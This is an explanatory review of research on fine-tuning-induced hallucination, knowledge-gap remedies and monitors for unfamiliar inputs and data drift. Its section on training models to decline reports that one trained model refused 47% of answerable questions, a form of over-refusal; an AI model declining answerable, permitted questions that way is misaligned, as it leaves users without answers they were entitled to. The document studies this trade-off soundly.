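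*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and reports most of its figures for the smallest, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The researchers trained this model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts held out of the training data. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all. When the researchers repeated the training without the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high throughout, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

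They also tried updating only part of the network. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, while feed-forward layers process each word's internal representation separately.

| Layers updated | Training facts | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
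| All | Known only | – | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still got 94.6% of the known training facts right, so it had learned the format. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model responds without changing what it knows, but it does not fill a knowledge gap.

To fill the gap, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained the model for one pass on the known facts and kept a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then trained the "student" on all the facts, minimising

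$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\;\overline{\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}}$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second measures how far the student's probabilities for each possible next word y have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the words of the training answer. The weight λ, here 1, sets the strength of this penalty. The temperature τ, here 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

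Suppose the teacher's sharpened probabilities for the country of Milan are 0.9 for Italy and 0.1 for Greece. If the student's probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If they stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is zero. For a new fact, the two terms conflict because the teacher does not favour the correct answer, but the prediction error was strong enough for the student to learn it anyway.

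With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points). Several methods that limit changes to the weights left that accuracy at 78–84%. The self-distillation result is strong because the penalty applies only to training examples but also protects other facts.

The remedies also worked on more ordinary data, 15,000 examples from the instruction-following dataset Alpaca. Another language model judged the quality of the answers.

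| Training | Answers the judge preferred | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that standard training ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy reached in any run. Accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than before training. Ordinary instruction data seem to reduce accuracy much less than a dataset in which half the facts are new.

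### Why learning one fact disturbs another

One possible cause is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches the model to guess. Another is that the model has limited storage, so new facts displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third, that new facts interfere with old ones with similar internal representations.

To compare these explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with any number of random identifiers up to a million. If storage were the problem, a million identifiers should have displaced as many real facts as a million names did.

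Kaplan and colleagues created intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. They trained on 10,000 places of each type, and the intermediate names gave intermediate results. Before the training, they measured similarity to real cities on a scale where 1 means identical direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
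| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which a vector k represents each place and a vector u each answer. One training step that teaches the answer a for a new place j changes the score of answer y for an old place h by

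$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where η is the step size and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, and raises it more the more alike the two places look to the network.

The formula explains the order in the table, but it does not easily explain the larger experiment. In the full account, the disturbance to an old fact grows with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to it. At a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers score at least 200,000 on this measure, while 10,000 name-like places can score at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did less. Perhaps some of the measured similarity is common to all inputs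 and harmless. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and the experiments support interference whether or not this formula is right.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a model about some of the people through short biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned people not covered in the biographies, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a small number of unfamiliar people severely reduced this accuracy if none of the questions about that attribute concerned familiar people, so the overall share of new facts is a poor guide to the risk.

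The damage was mostly to tasks with similar wording. After training on a reasoning task with unfamiliar people, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues also found that the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering, which would make it easier to confuse one person with another.

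Their remedy changes only the order of the training data and leaves the loss as it was. They trained on unfamiliar people first and kept some familiar ones, 20% of the total, for the end. Accuracy on old facts then came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. Mixing in the same examples at random worked less well. A developer who already has a list of known facts can try this with almost no extra work.

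### Further pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval

Developers can also continue pretraining on documents that contain the missing facts, or use retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged. When somebody asks a question, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then only has to read the answer there, much as the annotators of the Swiss driving images used a second photograph to resolve unclear pixels.

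*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on events from 2024, after the pretraining data of the three tested models ended. Two other AI models wrote more than 10,000 questions from Wikipedia passages about the events. Each question required combining several pieces of information and had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

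| Model | Unchanged | Further pretraining | Retrieval | Question-and-answer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning scored highest, but the comparison favours it. Different AI models wrote the training and test questions from the same passages, so the fine-tuned models had already been trained on questions about the events in the test. Yang and colleagues also gave these models a new output layer, trained to choose among the answer options. On an older set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 41 to 48 points, even though pretraining had probably already covered many of those facts. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how to answer this type of question.

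The poor result for further pretraining is also hard to generalise from. Yang and colleagues updated the models only through small additions to the attention layers, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment the attention layers learned almost no new facts. Davidson and colleagues updated all the weights on ten paraphrases of each fact, and most of their models learned to state nearly all the facts. Training on plain text can fill a knowledge gap, but it seems to require repeating the facts in varied wording and updating enough of the network.

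Retrieval more than doubled accuracy without any training on the events. The model still got a quarter to a third of the questions wrong, even though each one came from a passage in the searchable collection. Either the search missed a necessary passage, or the model failed to combine what the search returned.

Retrieval has another advantage when a fact changes, because an operator can replace the old document. Davidson and colleagues trained models on new answers to facts the models had already learned. The models then gave the new answers but still said yes when asked whether the old ones were correct, presumably because the training data contained no statement that the old answers were wrong. A developer who checks an update only by asking for the fact would miss this.

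A fine-tuned model can score well on familiar questions despite having learned little. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions. They then tested the model on the names of 39 functions and settings from the library. Of these names, 23 made the purpose clear, such as "cancel_job", and 16 were uncommon or uninformative, such as "test_cache". The model took a series of tests on each name, continuing to the next test only if it had passed the one before.

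| Test | Revealing names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Give the right name for a task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 of 9 | – |

Porwal and colleagues report the second result for uncommon names as 0% retrieval, which is correct but based on only three names. The 3 of 16 in the first test is better evidence. Most of the model's good descriptions seem to have come from the names themselves, since it was right about only one of nine when given plausible alternatives. The dataset was small and the model old, so a larger effort might well succeed. But a company that tested its model only on questions like those in its training set would have seen the 80% and missed the problem.

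### Training a model to decline

When a gap is too expensive to fill, developers can train the model to say that it does not know. (Operators can also add a separate monitor that flags doubtful answers in use.) Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all the questions, their figures give:

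| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model gave 34.6 points fewer wrong answers, but also 6.7 points fewer right ones, so declining to answer is better if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is true for most uses, though perhaps not for a quiz. The new labels also prevented the damage from longer training, because the model no longer had any unknown facts to learn.

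Longer answers are harder to label, because one answer can mix known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote the answers in a set of 3,468 prompts so that they contained only what the untrained model could recall. Their method works as follows:

1. Another AI model splits each training answer into single claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
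2. The model to be trained answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
4. The other AI model removes the unknown claims from the training answer. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

This kept 79.4% of the factual claims. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked it to write 500 short biographies and describe 500 other subjects. An automated system checked the claims against Wikipedia or web pages. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the reported percentages.

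| Task | Training answers | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 |
| Other subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | About 2,500 |
| Other subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | About 1,200 |

In the biographies, the model lost half of its supported claims and more than three quarters of its unsupported ones. One of the study's scores rose from 34% to 76%, but it counts every refusal as fully correct, so it does not reflect the loss of supported claims.

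The drawback is clearer on questions that have an answer. In one test, half the questions contained invented words and had no answer. The model trained on rewritten answers declined 79% of these, compared with 51% for the model trained on the originals. But the reported figures imply that it also declined 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24%. It had become more likely to decline in general, and only slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

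A further experiment tested what makes a model decline. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied how many of the claims in the other answers the model already knew. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when it was trained on only known claims, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were. The refusal examples therefore had little effect unless the model also knew the claims in the other answers.

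This looks like the habit of guessing that Kaplan and colleagues' test with random identifiers seemed to be evidence against. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The test with identifiers showed that answering questions about unfamiliar places does not by itself erase familiar facts. Many of the biographies are about people the model never had much information about, so a habit of guessing can produce false claims about them without any forgetting. Self-distillation addresses the forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it makes a model more likely to acknowledge a gap.

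### How often current models answer wrongly or decline

The models in these experiments are small compared with leading systems. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures leading systems' factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The other columns below follow from the published accuracy and net score.

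| Model and time of measurement | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement since the spring is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

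Most of this improvement came from greater knowledge. Wrong answers fell by two thirds, while the share of questions that the models declined or partly answered hardly changed. Even so, when Claude Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time (12 of every 21 such questions). Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and the lowest on its list is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate does not mean that a model has few knowledge gaps, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

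Developers can also move a model along this trade-off from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. The two versions are equally good only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If it does c times as much harm, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1+c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9. For a question about a drug dose, c might be 9, and a hospital would then do better with the version that declines more.

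## Tests of monitors: can a system tell when it is outside what it learned?

A knowledge gap that remains after development does less harm if a monitor detects when the system runs into it. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) propose pairing a neural network with a "supervisor" that computes an uncertainty score for every input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. The system then falls back on something safer, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the road or passing an image to a person. How well this works depends on the score.

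### Scores for single inputs

The score that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the monitor flags an input if the highest probability is low or the entropy of the distribution is high. This adds almost no computation, but Weiss and Tonella note that such probabilities can severely overstate how reliable a network is.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions:

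$$h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m)$$

For the pale strip beside the road, the three models gave "sidewalk" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The entropy of that average is 0.693 nats. The models' separate entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448 nats. The disagreement is the difference, 0.245 nats. If all three models had given 0.5, it would be zero. Aldomà and colleagues point out that the disagreement among M models cannot exceed ln M, however strange the input. For five models, that limit is 1.61 nats.

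A feature-distance monitor uses the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final output. For each class c, developers record the average features μ of the training images, and they also record how the features vary around these averages (Σ). The score of a new input with features e is its distance from the nearest class:

$$s=\min_c\;(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu_c)$$

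If there were only one feature, with a mean of 10 in the nearest class and a standard deviation of 2, an input with a value of 16 would score ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9.

Developers can score inputs by density using a separate model trained to estimate p(x), the domain factor in Brando and colleagues' formula. They then flag inputs to which that model gives a low probability.

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random foreign input scores as stranger than a random familiar one. They also report how many foreign inputs a monitor misses at the threshold where it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

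### Foreign inputs with familiar features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it correctly classified 95% of new images of those three classes. When they showed it dogs, feature distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and the training task did not require the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs.

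A network with three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and foreign images, labelled as such. No real monitor has labelled examples of unexpected inputs. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the most difficult foreign collections from the familiar images, and Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any monitor that uses those features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have separated a few more.

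Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error in feature distance. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given foreign collection, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance which foreign inputs to expect.

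Networks' confidence could be low on familiar images and high on foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which can make the correct label ambiguous, and confidence separated these familiar images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were as confident on foreign pictures of striped textures as on familiar images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, confidence scores missed more than 60% of foreign images on average across 14 networks.

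The same happened with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It failed to flag more than 95% of the sentence pairs from one outside dataset and more than 92% from another. The first dataset poses the same task as the training data, though, so the model may have answered many of its pairs correctly, and those would not have needed an alarm.

### Remedies that did not repair it

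Ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve the problem of detecting inputs outside what a model learned. If the models in an ensemble were trained on unlimited images of airplanes, cats and trucks, they could all agree on how to classify a dog, even though they had never seen one. Li and colleagues tested this with a method that approximates the range of plausible settings for a network's last layer. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training images. This fits Young's theorem that ignorance can remain even after disagreement vanishes.

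In outlier exposure, developers also train the network to give all classes equal probability on foreign images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the foreign images. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%.

Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

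Larger networks learn more features, but progress on the difficult cases is slow. Even with the largest network compared, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of over 5% on foreign images similar to ImageNet's. The best practical score did considerably worse than the oracle.

Density monitors have a different problem because they ignore how foreign inputs are distributed. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density monitor gives −2 and 2 the same score because they are equally probable among familiar inputs. But 2 is about 7 times as probable among foreign inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 1/400 as probable. A better estimate of p(x), the density of familiar inputs, would not help. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection improved as they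 made the density model worse.

Their case is strongest for new classes, where every answer the model can give is wrong. When the classes stay the same, an operator usually wants to know whether the prediction is wrong, not whether the input is foreign. Shapiro and colleagues' clear-weather model did almost as well in snow, so a perfect snow detector would have replaced many good predictions with the fallback. Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty by the chance that the prediction is wrong, and confidence may be more useful for estimating that chance than a perfect test for foreign inputs.

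### Inputs from far away

Detectors do better on inputs that differ a lot from the training data. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ten standard detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found average AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.84. The detectors rated butterflies and handwritten digits as most foreign. They rated mirror images of the familiar pictures, and pictures with small changes designed to fool the network, as closer to the familiar ones.

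With ImageNet as the familiar collection, the same ten detectors averaged only 0.48 to 0.65, and most were close to chance (0.5). The foreign collections again included handwritten digits. A detector that recognised all the digits as foreign and still averaged 0.5 would have done worse than chance on the rest. Inputs far from the familiar collection are evidently easier to detect in some settings, but distance does not guarantee detection.

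### How many alarms are right

Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1 in 54.

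This detector would have an AUROC of about 0.99 if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. AUROC does not depend on how common foreign inputs are, so it does not show how few of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% and the hit rate were less than 40%, as Li and colleagues found for confidence scores, at most about 1 alarm in 126 would be right.

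Whether this is tolerable depends on how disruptive each alarm is. A radiologist could take a second look at 5% of scans, but a car could not hand over control on 5% of its camera frames.

However, unfamiliar inputs often come in runs, which makes them easier to detect. Snow, for example, can last for hours. If a detector flags 5% of clear images and 40% of snowy ones, it will flag about 2 or 3 images out of 50 in clear weather and about 20 in snow. An alarm that requires at least ten flags would rarely miss snow or go off in clear weather, provided the detector's errors are independent. Errors on consecutive video frames are not independent, because the frames are so similar.

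### Comparing batches

A drift detector pools inputs in this way. In industry the usual measure is the population stability index, according to Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. An operator divides a variable into bins, often chosen so that each holds an equal share of the reference data. If bin j holds a share p of the reference data and a share q of the new batch, the index is

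$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (q_j-p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Suppose half the reference images are dark and half are bright, and in the new batch 70% are dark. The dark bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067 and the bright bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, so the index is about 0.17. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 indicates little change, 0.10 to 0.25 indicates moderate change, and anything higher requires action. This shift is therefore moderate. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper cutoff at 0.2.

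Ba explains that these limits have no statistical justification, because the index also depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes. If nothing has changed, then for a reference of n inputs, a batch of m and r bins,

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. For two bins and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold for this quantity is 3.84. With 50 images in each set, the shift to 70/30 gives 25 × 0.169 = 4.2, which is just enough. With 40 in each it gives 3.4, which could be chance. With 10,000 in each, even a shift from 50/50 to 51.6/48.4 would set off an alarm, although its index is only 0.001 and it probably makes no practical difference.

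In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted how often drift detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh compared fixed reference data from a 14-variable income survey with a new batch drawn from the same distribution, so every alarm was false. One detector trained a classifier to tell old data from new, as in the estimate of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, and raised an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reached 0.6. Another was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The numbers are days with a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

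| Batch size | Stability index above 0.2 | Old-versus-new classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Ba's formula largely explains the first row. With ten bins and a very large reference, chance alone gives a batch of 50 an average index of about 9/50 = 0.18, just under the threshold. A monitor that counts an alarm on any of the 14 variables will raise one almost every day.

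Singh then gradually raised the ages of people in the new data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the drift on up to 90% of the days and the classifier on up to 46%. The maximum mean discrepancy detector, which had raised almost no false alarms, also detected almost nothing. Singh reports that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without the stricter thresholds, so that finding is doubtful.

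*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a test in which researchers set the thresholds of drift detectors on shuffled data, then ran the detectors on two real streams in their original order. Between 68% and 99% of runs raised an alarm, even though the researchers had not inserted any drift. Some alarms reflected natural changes in the streams, and others arose because neighbouring records resemble each other. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the inserted drift.

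### From changed inputs to wrong answers

All these tests detect changes in the inputs, and many such changes are harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes this objection, noting that such tests are completely independent of the model's performance. An operator would prefer an alarm that goes off only when errors increase.

The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence. If its probabilities are well calibrated and average 0.9 over a thousand predictions, about 900 should be right. But calibration may fail when the data shift, which is when the operator needs the estimate. Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes a sequential test of this kind. *Reliably Detecting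 Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between plausible models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. It reports that the method's detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

A third method converts the distance between a batch and the training data into an expected error rate. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, proceed as follows:

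1. Build calibration batches in which the model's accuracy ranges from high to low, for example by adding corrupted images.
2. Measure each batch's statistical distance from the training data, along with the model's error rate on it.
3. Fit a curve that gives the error rate for each distance.
4. In use, measure the distance of each new batch and read the expected error rate off the curve. A distance larger than any in the calibration set counts as 100% error.

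Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates this on a network that recognises German traffic signs, calibrated on images with artificial blur and fog. The estimate was between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers. The high estimates are right, since a house number is never a traffic sign, but this is a success on inputs that are far from traffic signs.

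In a second test, the estimate for a person detector was at most 0.15 on familiar images and about 0.44 on Cityscapes images of city streets. The two sets of batches did not overlap. The demonstration does not include a count of the people the detector missed in the street images, so the 0.44 shows that the images were different but does not establish that the detector was wrong almost half the time.

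No method of this kind can detect pure concept drift, but a few labels help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled inputs, for which another model supplies provisional labels. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R=\hat R_{\text{provisional, unlabelled}}+\left(\hat R_{\text{true, labelled}}-\hat R_{\text{provisional, labelled}}\right)$$

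For example, suppose the provisional labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled sample they imply 9%, but the true error rate there is 12%. The provisional labels understate the error rate by 3 points on that sample, so adding 3 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%. On average, this correction removes the bias no matter how poor the provisional labels are, but poor labels make the estimate noisier.

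The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since release exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. The upper bound is computed once, from data collected before release. The lower bound is designed to hold at all steps at once, so the operator can check repeatedly while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most of their experiments, a high limit for a system where an alarm means taking the model out of use.

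One test applied the monitor to a classifier of small photographs while the images became gradually noisier. At each step the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The classifier's true error crossed the limit at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and a monitor that used no labels raised none during the test.

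Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, and a rise of up to 5 points is tolerated. The average takes another 333 steps to reach 10%, and the alarm cannot be justified before then. An operator who needs to detect sudden failures would want an average over recent inputs only.

### Tracking the coverage of prediction sets

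Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. Developers compute a strangeness score for each example in a labelled calibration set, such as the distance between the prediction and the correct value. The set for a new input contains every answer that would not make the new example stranger than, say, 90% of the calibration examples. If new data come from the same distribution as the calibration set, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct answer.

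An operator can monitor this coverage once the correct answers are known. With 90% sets, about 10 correct answers in 100 should fall outside their sets, give or take 3, so 20 would be strong evidence of a change.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, turn this into a continuous test that works like a series of bets. For each new example, they calculate a p-value, the share of scores that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bettor who starts with 1 unit and expects small values multiplies their wealth each time by

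$$1-(p-0.5)$$

This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. The probability that their wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the examples become strange and every p-value is 0.1, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.4, which takes it past 100 after 14 examples. The actual method also spreads its bets, because the operator does not know in advance whether the p-values will fall or rise.

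Prinster and colleagues run a second test that uses only the inputs, and compare the two. They illustrate this with simulated data modelled on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' ages:

- When somewhat more patients were young adults, a group well represented in the training data, the input test detected the change. The method then reweighted the calibration examples and raised no alarm.
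- When patients were much older than those in the training data, the input test detected the change, but reweighting could not correct for it, and the main test raised an alarm.
- When the disease became more severe in children, the main test raised an alarm and the input test did not, which points to concept drift.

The reweighting is importance weighting, so it cannot help with ages that the calibration data doesn't cover. The main test also needs the correct answer for every example, so it can't warn a hospital before the diagnoses come back.

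### Monitors for language models

A language model can express one answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of confidence. An operator can instead ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the group sizes. If the model gives the year 1912 six times out of ten, 1913 three times and 1915 once, the entropy is 0.90 nats. If it gives the same year all ten times, the entropy is zero.

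Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' test, comparing a model's repeated answers can be done on a user's new question. But it cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. It can also raise a false alarm when a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a river in France". Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer will be right. Developers train it on questions for which they have checked the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues found that models could judge answers before they could state them, which suggests that a model can contain information about correctness that its answers don't show. But a probe is also a trained model, with its own domain mismatch. If developers train it on trivia questions, they have to test it again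 on questions about drug doses before relying on it there.

Operators can also monitor a language model's whole stream of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small model that answered exam questions, adding harder ones from step 200. The average error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or step 530 with labels alone. When a stronger model, GPT-4.1, supplied the provisional labels, the alarm came at step 450.

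For streams of free text, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses a betting test that keeps updating its hypothesis about how the text is changing. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected shifts faster than tests with a fixed hypothesis at the same false-alarm level. Thirty calibration examples were enough to control false alarms. When the shift was simple to describe, monitors in which a language model named the changing concepts were the fastest, and they also gave the operator an idea of what to fix.

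### Separate alarms for separate hazards

Li and colleagues' oracle is unrealistic only because developers do not know which foreign inputs will turn up. For a hazard they can name, such as fog or dusk, they can collect examples and train that kind of classifier. They can also give each hazard its own response.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube. A sensor score measures how far the arm's readings are from normal ones, using the same distance formula as for image features. A physics score measures how much the arm's movement differs from the predictions of five networks that learned its normal behaviour. Kumar and colleagues also trained these networks on noisy readings so that sensor noise alone would hardly raise the physics score. When the sensor score is high, the system averages five new readings, and when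 the physics score is high, it reduces the arm's movements by 30%.

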